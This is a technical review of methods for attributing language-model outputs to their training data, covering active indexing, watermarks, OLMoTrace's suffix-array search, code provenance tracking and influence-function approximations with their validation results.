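Active indexing is difficult to apply to real training sets because they are so large. The model mentioned by Morris and colleagues was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, almost 40,000 times as many as this collection contains. At seven synthetic tokens for every original one, active indexing would require more than 100 trillion additional tokens. To avoid this, Khalifa and colleagues suggest adding identifiers only to sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia.

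Storage may be a problem too. Picking out one document among a billion takes about 30 bits, so linking just one fact from each of a billion documents to a random identifier would take about 30 billion bits. At an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, that would fill a model with 8 billion parameters. A title that partly follows from the document's content takes fewer bits to learn, but for the same reason it is easier to guess. The smaller storage requirement may be one reason why titles worked much better than numbers in a preliminary test by Huang and colleagues.

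Training on a narrow collection can also make a model worse at predicting other text. After Huang and colleagues trained a model only on the fictitious articles with active indexing, its perplexity on Wikipedia, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, rose from 6.7 to 26.5. Training on the same articles without titles raised it to 32.2, so the identifiers were not the main cause. Mixing identifiers into the original pretraining might avoid this damage, but both research groups added them only after pretraining.

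### Watermarks and dataset tags

Another approach marks the source within the text. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed one such method, WASA, in *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, later published as *WASA* (Lu and colleagues, 2025). WASA assigns each data provider a watermark of ten invisible characters and inserts it into the provider's most distinctive sentences. The model learns to produce the watermark along with similar text, and a program can then read the provider's identity from the output.

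When ten fields of research stood in for ten providers, the watermark identified the right one 74.8% of the time for GPT-2 and 77.4% for Llama 2. With 50 providers, accuracy fell to 56.4% and 63.2%. The method isn't meant for individual documents, which contain too little text for the model to learn a watermark. Pang and colleagues point out that watermarks are also of limited use for existing models, because they have to be in the training data from the start.

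*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a visible tag for each dataset. When developers put a special marker before a prompt, the model adds the tag of the dataset its answer came from. Developers can also put a dataset's tag in the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset. In tests with five datasets, Llama 3 8B gave the right tag 95.9% of the time. The method also worked with a separate tag for each of 199 fictitious authors. Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would scale to millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags.

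### Does an identifier show where knowledge came from?

When a model correctly cites a fictitious document, it names the original source of the fact, because no other document contained it. A real document may repeat a fact the model had already learned elsewhere, so a correct citation may not name the original source. Suppose a model learned from an encyclopedia article during pretraining that a bridge opened in 1932. Further training then adds a tourist page that gives the same year and has an identifier. The model may learn to connect "1932" with the tourist page and cite it, although it already knew the year. It can't cite the encyclopedia article, because that article has no identifier.

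Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing teaches a model each fact alongside its document's title, so producing the title is evidence both that the model learned the fact from that document and that the document supports it. That seems right only if the model had no other source for the fact. Models commonly see Wikipedia articles and scientific papers like the ones they used in pretraining, and Huang and colleagues note that models already remember many Wikipedia titles.

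There is also evidence that models treat citation as a matching task rather than a record of how they arrived at an answer. The actively indexed model ranked the right title first for 66.4% of the correct answers that researchers supplied, compared with 54.2% of the answers it generated itself, presumably because its own answers were less often correct. In another 6.2% of cases, it named the right document after giving a wrong answer.

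The other two methods raise the same doubt. WASA defines a text's source as the provider whose data it correlates with most, which measures resemblance rather than influence. If someone strips the watermark from an output, the model can regenerate the right one from the remaining text 71.6% of the time. DebugLM's tests used questions that were not in the training data. A tag counted as correct if it matched the dataset the question came from, so a model could do well by recognizing the kind of question. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier with no access to the model's internal states scored 98.0%, slightly better than Llama 3.

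Mo and colleagues reply with a harder test, in which the model answers with only the letter of a multiple-choice option. The outside methods failed badly on some data, while DebugLM still gave the right tags. They conclude that the model has learned a real link between its knowledge and the source. But the outside methods were apparently given only the letter, whereas the model was also given the question. A classifier given the question too would be a fairer comparison.

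Learned identifiers can still be useful. If a model gives the title of a supporting document, readers can check the answer against it, and developers can use a tag that usually identifies the right dataset to decide where to start looking for an error. But showing that the source influenced the answer would require retraining the model without it.

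## Can searching the training text find the source?

A model can reliably name its training documents only if its developers train it to. Anyone who has the training text can instead search it for the words in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presented the first system to do this in real time for a training set of trillions of tokens.

OLMoTrace works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data. The training data for one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents totaling 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace highlights phrases in an answer that also appear in those documents, and the reader can click on a phrase to see where it appears.

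### An index of every position in the text

Reading 4.6 trillion tokens for each answer would take far too long. OLMoTrace therefore uses infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024). Its index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For a corpus consisting only of "the bridge opened and the bridge closed", the sorted list is:

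| Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 4 | and the bridge closed |
| 6 | bridge closed |
| 2 | bridge opened and the bridge closed |
| 7 | closed |
| 3 | opened and the bridge closed |
| 5 | the bridge closed |
| 1 | the bridge opened and the bridge closed |

The index stores only the positions, because the words are already in the corpus. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so "the bridge" starts the last two rows and no others. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the middle row, narrows the search to the half of the list where the phrase must be, and repeats. Even for trillions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

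Infini-gram needs 2 bytes per token for the text and 5 for the position. At that rate, the index for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct takes up about 32 terabytes, and it can stay on disk during a search.

### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace first finds the longest matches. From each position in the answer, it looks up all the remaining text. The corpus rarely contains all of it, but the place where it would fit in the sorted list is enough to find the longest match. If the answer is "the bridge opened in 1932", it belongs just after the last row of the table. That row shares the answer's first three words and no other row shares more, so the longest match is "the bridge opened". OLMoTrace discards the match from the second word, "bridge opened", because it lies inside the longer one. Matches also can't continue past the end of a sentence, and they can't begin or end partway through a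 word.

Many of the remaining spans are stock phrases, so the next step keeps only the rarest. The score of a span is the product of its tokens' probabilities, where *p*(*w*) is the share of all training tokens that are *w*:

$$\text{score}(w_1 \ldots w_n) = p(w_1) \times p(w_2) \times \cdots \times p(w_n)$$

Here are two spans with invented probabilities, counting each word as one token:

| Span | Word probabilities | Score |
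|---|---|---|
| it is one of the | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.003 × 0.03 × 0.05 | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| cantilever bridge opened | 0.000001 × 0.00005 × 0.0001 | 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |

The span about the cantilever bridge is shorter, but its score is 90,000 times lower, so OLMoTrace would keep it first. The number of spans it keeps is 5% of the answer's token count, or 23 spans for a 450-token answer. An early version kept the longest spans instead. Switching to this score raised the share of top-ranked documents that GPT-4o judged relevant from 57% to 64%. But the score treats words as independent, so a familiar phrase made of unusual words, such as "hocus pocus", looks rarer than it is.

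For each span it keeps, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans and combines excerpts from the same document. Finally, BM25 ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the whole answer.

Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens. Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on one machine without a graphics processor.

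### What a match shows

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the matching document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, a technology news site, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

Intuition is less reliable for short matches, because people also write phrases that happen to be in the corpus. In the infini-gram paper, Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with a 360-billion-token collection after removing overlapping documents from it. At a typical position, the preceding six tokens still occurred in the collection. OLMo's training data is about 13 times as large, so chance matches should be longer.

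In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025), a software developer, described asking Olmo 3 to write his conference bio. The model wrongly stated that he works at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about someone else, and none of the documents it displayed related to him. Irrelevant matches aren't unusual. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o judged only 55% of the top five documents relevant.

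Even a relevant match may not reveal how the model arrived at its answer. In one of the case studies in the OLMoTrace paper, a model solved a competition problem in mathematics, and the tool found one step of the calculation word for word in the training data:

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

The model may have memorized this line. But anyone who applies the formula correctly will write the same line, so the training text would contain a match even if the model had worked it out.

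The tool can also miss the real source. Suppose the encyclopedia article lists the bridge's opening year in a table, and a tourist page in the training data contains the sentence "the bridge opened in 1932". A model could learn the year from the table and put it in a sentence that matches only the tourist page. The sentence might also match a page about a different bridge, so readers have to open the matching page before treating it as support.

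### A correction to merged spans

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*) rebuilt OLMoTrace to check large batches of model output against training data. They worked from its description because Ai2 had published only part of the tool's code, and they also wrote a faster alternative, SimpleTrace. Both tools found the source document for all 192 passages copied from three training sets. SimpleTrace was about 19 times as fast on the largest training set.

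SimpleTrace also fixes a flaw in how OLMoTrace merges spans. Suppose one document contains "the bridge opened in 1932" and another contains "in 1932 after eight years of work". If a model writes "the bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work", OLMoTrace merges the two overlapping matches and highlights the whole sentence, although no document contains it. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model copied the sentence.

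SimpleTrace merges two spans only if the combined text occurs in the corpus. This rule should keep nearly all overlapping spans separate, because if the combined text did occur in the corpus, the first step would already have found it as a single match.

### How readily models reproduce training text

Researchers usually test memorization by trying to make a model recite its training data. Barmina and colleagues also measured how often models do so when nobody is trying to make them. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Comma; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish; and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. All three are base models, which have not had the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot.

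They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, because shorter ones can easily arise by chance. They had checked that none of their test prompts appeared in the training data as whole sentences, yet the prompts shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and never more than 49. They also cite a result from Cooper and colleagues, who gave OLMo 2 passages to continue. The model produced the exact next 50 tokens for 0.74% of passages from its training data but only 0.02% of other passages. The difference was much smaller when only the next 10 tokens had to match. The model then completed the other passages about a quarter as often as those from its training data.

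The ranges in this table cover four combinations of model and training set:

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure comes from OLMo 3. The researchers inspected 100 of its unprompted outputs, chosen for having the most complete or longest matches, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. Comma's long matches were largely software licenses, code and page templates. Many such texts occur repeatedly in the training data, but duplication doesn't explain all the matches. When the researchers counted only spans that occur once, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs still contained a long match.

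*Mimir* (2026) applied the same method to a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Ordinary prompts produced only two matches of 50 tokens or more, while prompts taken from training documents led to long matches with 847 documents.

These results suggest that most of what OLMoTrace highlights in an ordinary answer will be too short to rule out a chance match, although chat training could change how often models recite training text. A long match is much better evidence of memorization, but it may not identify the source. When Barmina and colleagues prompted models with the opening of a document, the models reproduced the document's next 50 tokens in 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches were with other documents. In OLMo 3's training data, the text at the start of a long match typically occurred between 18 and 71 times, depending on the prompt, and any of those copies could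 have contributed.

Exact matching also understates how much text models have memorized. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that OLMo 2 is often much more likely to produce a near copy of a passage than an exact one. One changed word splits the match in two, and each part may be too short to stand out.

### When renamed variables hide the source of code

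Near copies are especially common in programming, where people rename variables to suit their own project. Suppose the training text contains the line "for item in basket: total += item.price", and a model writes "cart" for "basket" and "amount" for "total". The longest exact matches are then "for item in" and "+= item.price", which thousands of files might contain.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how much this matters. They cut fragments from code files and replaced some of the frequently used names with random strings. Each search then had to find the original among 100,000 files. They compared OLMoTrace with their own method, HybridSourceTracker, using the mean reciprocal rank. A search scores 1 if it ranks the right file first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the table gives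 the average as a percentage:

| Fragment length in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which rarely contain a renamed variable. Longer fragments contain more renamed variables, which break its matches into pieces that appear in many files.

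HybridSourceTracker first uses a neural network to turn the fragment into a vector and retrieve the 100 files with the most similar vectors. It then ranks those files with Winnowing, an older method for detecting plagiarism. Winnowing removes spaces and comments, converts every run of five characters into a number, and keeps a selection of these numbers as the file's fingerprints. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints that include its name, so the rest still match.

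The comparison seems to favor HybridSourceTracker, because its results come from a test that applied the renaming procedure to only half of the fragments. That probably explains little of the gap, since raising the chance of replacing each name from 10% to 60% lowered the method's average score by only four points. A more important limitation is that no language model wrote the fragments. The test shows that the method can find a known file among 100,000, but real training sets contain billions, and model-written code may combine several sources or have no particular source.

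Code is easier to attribute to its authors than web pages are. The files in this dataset come with detected licenses and permanent identifiers from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. The identifiers lead to a file's repository and revision history, and from there to its authors.

### Ranking documents by meaning

Short answers are difficult to trace by their wording. In tests by Mo and colleagues, BM25, which ranks documents by matching words, failed completely on one dataset of short answers. Searching by meaning can do better, but it may return documents on the same topic that don't contain the answer.

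Li and colleagues designed FakeWiki, the test collection in *DataDignity*, to catch this mistake. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They also produced rewritten versions, which count as correct sources, and decoys. If an article gave the opening year of an invented bridge, its decoy might describe the same bridge in similar words but omit or change the year. They trained nine open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the collection and asked them five questions about each article.

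The researchers compared eleven existing search methods with two of their own. The first, ScoringModel, is a small neural network that takes features of the answer and of each document, drawn from text embeddings and the language model's internal states. It learns from pairs of answers and correct sources by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(r, D^+)}}{e^{s(r, D^+)} + \sum_{D \in \mathcal{N}} e^{s(r, D)}}$$

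Here *s*(*r*, *D*) is the score for response *r* and document *D*, *D*<sup>+</sup> is a correct source, and 𝒩 is a set of wrong documents that includes decoys. The loss is small when the correct source scores far above the wrong ones. The researchers trained ScoringModel on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

The other method, SteerFuse, needs no such training. It estimates whether pushing the model's internal state toward the state it has when reading a document would make the answer more likely. It combines this estimate with ordinary text similarity.

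The table shows how often at least one correct source was among the top ten documents, averaged over the nine models, in percent. For each model and type of question, the researchers used whichever existing method did best:

| Question | Best existing method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
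| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel has a substantial lead, but it usually failed to find the source of answers to indirect questions. The contribution of internal states is less clear. In SteerFuse, text similarity accounted for about 96% of the benefit of combining the two signals.

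The test also doesn't show that searching by words fails. MinHash, the only word-based method tested, scored 0.1% or less on the two largest models. But MinHash measures the overall overlap in wording between two texts, which is very small when one is a short answer and the other is a whole article. BM25, which should have been well suited to the unusual names of invented people and places, was not among the eleven methods.

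Ranking the article in the top ten also doesn't show that a method can recognize a decoy, because the list can include both. Results for the top-ranked document alone are more informative, and ScoringModel also had the best of these results for the two largest models.

Applying ScoringModel to a real training set would be much harder. OLMo's training set has almost a million times as many documents, and nobody has a list matching each answer to its source document for training the network. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of support within the collection but does not definitively show what caused the output.

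### Steerling's search by internal representation

Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs, has a built-in search by meaning that covers a full pretraining corpus. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe splitting the training text into about 11 billion chunks and using a separate embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Compressing each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64 reduced the index to 808 gigabytes.

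To trace an answer, the system runs each chunk of it through Steerling and averages the model's internal states into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A different model produced the vectors in the index, so a small network converts this vector into a comparable one of 1,024 numbers. The search then returns the training chunks with the most similar vectors.

Madsen and colleagues describe the method as a proxy for influence, not a causal measure, because the search measures only similarity. It doesn't estimate what Steerling would have written without a particular chunk, a calculation they consider intractable at this scale.

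The translated vector may be a weaker proxy than "internal representation" suggests. The researchers trained the translating network to output the embedding model's vector for the same chunk of text. If the network did this perfectly, the results would match those from running the embedding model on the answer without using Steerling's internal states, so any trace of where Steerling learned something would be an error in the translation.

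The paper's accuracy test also evaluates only the search. In searches for 1,000 chunks taken from the index, the chunk itself appeared among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. The compressed index therefore works well, but the figure doesn't measure whether the retrieved chunks influenced the model.

### When the training text is secret

Every method in this section needs the training text, so outsiders can't use any of them on most commercial models. Gurioli and colleagues argue that developers who don't release their data should at least let others query an index of it. This would reveal less than publishing the corpus, though someone might reconstruct parts of it with enough queries.

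Without such an index, outsiders can search a substitute. Infini-gram's public website searches several open collections, where an author could look for their book. In a study described by Barmina and colleagues, Aerni and colleagues compared chatbots' answers with a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web. Up to 15% of a chatbot's output consisted of passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the snapshot. The overlap with the training data could be higher, since the snapshot doesn't contain everything the models trained on. But 50 characters is only about ten words, and a match with a web page doesn't prove that the page was in the training data.

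Some products search for similar code themselves and show links to it. Gurioli and colleagues cite an evaluation by Bifolco and colleagues in which up to 48% of the links Gemini gave for its code were unrelated to the code.

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in the training data without searching that data, using signals such as how well the model predicts the text. A model may predict a text well just because the text is conventional, so the method usually needs calibration, and researchers disagree about how reliable it is for large language models. Even when it correctly identifies a training text, it doesn't show that the text was the source of a particular answer.

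## Can a training document's influence be calculated?

Searching the training text can show that a document contains the words of an answer, but not what the model would have written without that document. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model without the document, then repeating the process for every other document. Influence functions estimate the results of this retraining from the finished model, without doing it.

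### From a deleted document to a formula

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the text. If the model gives an answer the probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. Training looks for the weights *θ*\* with the lowest average loss over all *n* training documents. Suppose we give one document, *z*, a little extra weight *ε*:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z, \theta) \right]$$

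Setting *ε* = −1/*n* leaves the document out, because it cancels the document's share of the average. We therefore need to know how the best weights change with *ε*.

The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. At the lowest point it is zero, whatever the value of *ε*. Differentiating this condition at *ε* = 0 gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

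*H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other documents hold the weights firmly in place and one document can't move them far. Multiplying by the gradient for the output *q*, and setting *ε* to −1/*n*, gives the estimated change in the output's loss:

$$L_{\text{without } z}(q) - L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

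A positive result means the output would be less likely without the document. Papers usually drop the 1/*n*, which doesn't affect the ranking, and some report the effect of giving the document more weight, which reverses the sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to robust statistics in the 1970s and to a 2017 paper in which Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning.

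### A model with two weights

Imagine a model with two weights and 1,000 training documents. The first weight controls how readily the model writes any year after "opened in". Many documents bear on it, so the loss curves sharply in its direction, with a curvature of 8. The second weight connects one particular bridge with 1932. Few documents bear on that, and the curvature is 0.5. (Real weights don't have such tidy meanings.) If the gradient for the answer "1932" is (2, 1), three documents might score as follows:

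| Document | Gradient | Product of gradients | Product with inverse Hessian | Change in loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of opening years for other bridges | (4, 0) | 8 | 1.00 | +0.00100 |
| Encyclopedia article giving 1932 | (1, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.00425 |
| Local history page giving 1931 | (1, −2) | 0 | −3.75 | −0.00375 |

For the article, the calculation is 2 × 1 ÷ 8 plus 1 × 2 ÷ 0.5. Multiplying the gradients alone would rank the list of other bridges first. The inverse Hessian corrects this because hundreds of other documents teach the model what the list does, but hardly any teach it what the article does. Removing the article would lower the probability of "1932" by about 0.4% of its value, and removing the page giving 1931 would raise it by about as much.

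The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant to every curvature so that the Hessian has a well-behaved inverse. Adding 1 in this example would cut the article's score from 4.25 to 1.56 but the list's only from 1.00 to 0.89. The article still ranks higher, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of leaving out a document.

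### Why nobody calculates it exactly

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that makes 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, which would fill more than 100 million terabytes. Inverting it would be harder still, because the computation required grows with the cube of the number of weights (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*). The calculation also needs a gradient for every training document, and each gradient has one entry for every weight.

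One family of approximations simplifies the curvature. K-FAC treats each layer of the network separately. In a linear layer, the gradient from one token is the product of two shorter vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC therefore approximates the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for each vector, and inverts them separately. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full Hessian would have 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 34 million in total. EK-FAC makes another pass over the training data to correct the estimated curvature in each direction. Sindlinger and colleagues tried this correction and saw no clear benefit.

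Other methods shorten the gradients. A random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter vector, while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a method developed at Google DeepMind that reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers. The shorter vectors can be stored in an index, much like the document vectors in RAG, and reused for every later question. EK-FAC needs little storage, but its usual implementation recalculates the training gradients for each batch of questions.

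Even shortened gradients fill a lot of disk space. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, arrange each layer's shortened gradient as a grid of numbers and store two short vectors whose product approximates the grid. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) borrows this format and stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. LoRIF uses the saved space for longer projections, which improve accuracy more than storing short ones precisely.

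### Documents with large gradients

Some documents, especially long ones, have large gradients and score highly for almost any output. In the two-weight example, a long and repetitive page with the gradient (40, 4) would score 18, above the encyclopedia article's 4.25. TrackStar therefore divides each corrected gradient by its magnitude, so only its direction counts. The article then scores 0.94 out of 1 and the long page 0.75.

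When Chang and colleagues searched a full pretraining corpus for passages stating a given fact, this step raised the mean reciprocal rank of the first correct passage from 0.003 to 0.252. TrackStar also gives less weight to directions common to all the test questions, such as those reflecting the wording of a question template.

But normalization changes what the score measures. If the formula is right, deleting the long page would affect the answer more than deleting the article. The normalized score favors documents whose effect is concentrated on this output, which is probably what someone looking for a source wants. Normalization can also overcorrect. In tests with facts, Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame normalization, which gives a lot of weight to a single name in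 a very short text.

### The largest calculations so far

No calculation published by late 2026 appears to cover a very large model's full pretraining data. The largest model analyzed is apparently Apertus-70B, with 70 billion parameters, which Li and colleagues studied using LoRIF. They covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, not the far larger pretraining corpus. The index was about 1.3 terabytes, and scoring every example for 1,000 questions took 14 minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the relevance of the top-ranked example at 2.9 out of 5 on average.

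TrackStar seems to have been used to calculate influence across more pretraining data than any other method. Chang and colleagues applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens. The index filled 87 terabytes. OLMo's training text, which OLMoTrace searches in seconds, is almost 30 times as large as C4.

An earlier study, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, but according to Chang and colleagues it searched only a small part of the corpus for a few outputs. The study found that influence patterns vary significantly with model size, so results from a small model may not apply to a large one.

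### Checking the estimates

The most direct test is to delete a document and retrain. But a single document changes very little, and two training runs on identical data differ because of random choices during training. Li and colleagues therefore used only 1,024 training examples and GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. They removed 50 of the examples one at a time and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Noise in the measurements may account for some of the shortfall, but the result is modest for such a small task.

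Deleting a whole group of top-ranked documents produces a clearer effect, but every combination of output and method needs its own retrained model. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours.

Researchers can spread the cost by training a set of models on random subsets of the data and using them to test every method. For each subset, they add up the scores of the documents in it to predict how likely the output will be. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and what the retrained models do. Li and colleagues report these results for GPT-2 small, with times for 487 questions:

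| Method | Correlation | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, an earlier projection method | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| Product of gradients, no Hessian | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal states | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

The Hessian clearly matters. The last row is also a reason for caution about using similar internal states as a proxy for influence, as Steerling does, although Steerling compares them differently. Word matching did little better in another test of this kind. *STRIDE* (2026) trained models with up to 1.38 billion parameters on 256 subsets of their pretraining data, and TF-IDF, a word-matching formula related to BM25, had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.10.

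Retraining a large model hundreds of times is infeasible, so researchers use the tail-patch test instead. They train the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measure how much more likely the original answer becomes. This takes little compute, but it measures the effect of training on the passage again. A model may have learned a date from the passage early in training and have nothing left to learn from it. The passage would then score close to zero, even if the model could never have given the date without it.

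The test also favors gradient methods, because one small training step changes the answer's loss by roughly the product of the two gradients, which is close to what these methods calculate. A good tail-patch score therefore shows that the approximations are working, but it is weaker evidence about what happened in the original training run.

### Influential passages that don't state the fact

Akyürek and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for tracing facts to training data. They fine-tuned mT5, a Google language model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and selected facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. For each fact, an attribution method had to pick out the sentences stating it from a set containing all of them and up to 300 others.

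Their gradient method was TracIn, which leaves out the Hessian and adds up products of gradients from several points during training. They also compared the model's internal states and tried combining the two. BM25, which only matches words, served as the baseline. The table shows each method's best mean reciprocal rank, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Real facts | Made-up facts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
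| TracIn | 62.4 | 100.0 |
| Internal states | 64.3 | 99.6 |
| TracIn and internal states | 67.7 | 100.0 |

BM25 did best on real facts, even though it doesn't use the model. The made-up facts were about entities with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", which made matching words harder. The model also could not have learned these facts in pretraining. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that this mattered because mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia. If a model has already partly learned a fact, the sentences that state it produce small gradients.

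These results make the gradient methods look better than they are, because the sets were so small. Chang and colleagues repeated the test with TRAK, a projection method from 2023. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 with 300 wrong sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

TrackStar did far better than that in the search of C4. Chang and colleagues asked for the passages behind 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and used an entailment model to judge whether a passage stated the fact. Gecko is a text embedding model:

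| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in one of the top ten passages | Tail-patch: rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. The passages that best support an answer were mostly not the ones that most affected it.

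Some of TrackStar's top passages could reasonably support a guess. For the claim that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor also called Alemayehu. The model may have inferred an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. Other top passages look like plain errors, such as one about a video game podcast for the claim that Cadillac originated in Detroit.

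Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and TrackStar ranked passages stating the fact higher for larger models and later in training. They attribute this to more capable models relying more on text that states a fact and less on associations. The gap between influence and support was still wide in the 8-billion-parameter model. If the trend continues, the gap would be narrower in today's much larger models, but nobody has run the test on one.

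### Is the gap real or an estimation error?

The gap could mean that models learn facts from passages that don't state them, or that the methods fail to identify the passages that do, and there is evidence for both explanations.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and a second on Wikipedia without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences naming only one of the two when that name was fairly uncommon. On facts with enough coverage in the corpus, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model could evidently answer many of the questions without having seen a sentence that stated the answer, though the filter may have missed some of these sentences, and each question was multiple choice.

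The researchers then tested whether influence functions could find the deleted sentences behind the facts that the model had lost. With K-FAC, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences named both parts of the fact, and 66% named just one. Some of the sentences that named one part may have mattered, because the filter had removed sentences of that kind too. The methods were more successful with grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the same construction.

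*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of estimation error. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents containing invented facts, for example that a function with a new name always returns a certain value. The model could have learned these facts only from those documents, yet most gradient methods failed to identify the documents. EK-FAC recovered 70% when one document stated each fact and 45% when 50 did, while TRAK fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the unusual names.

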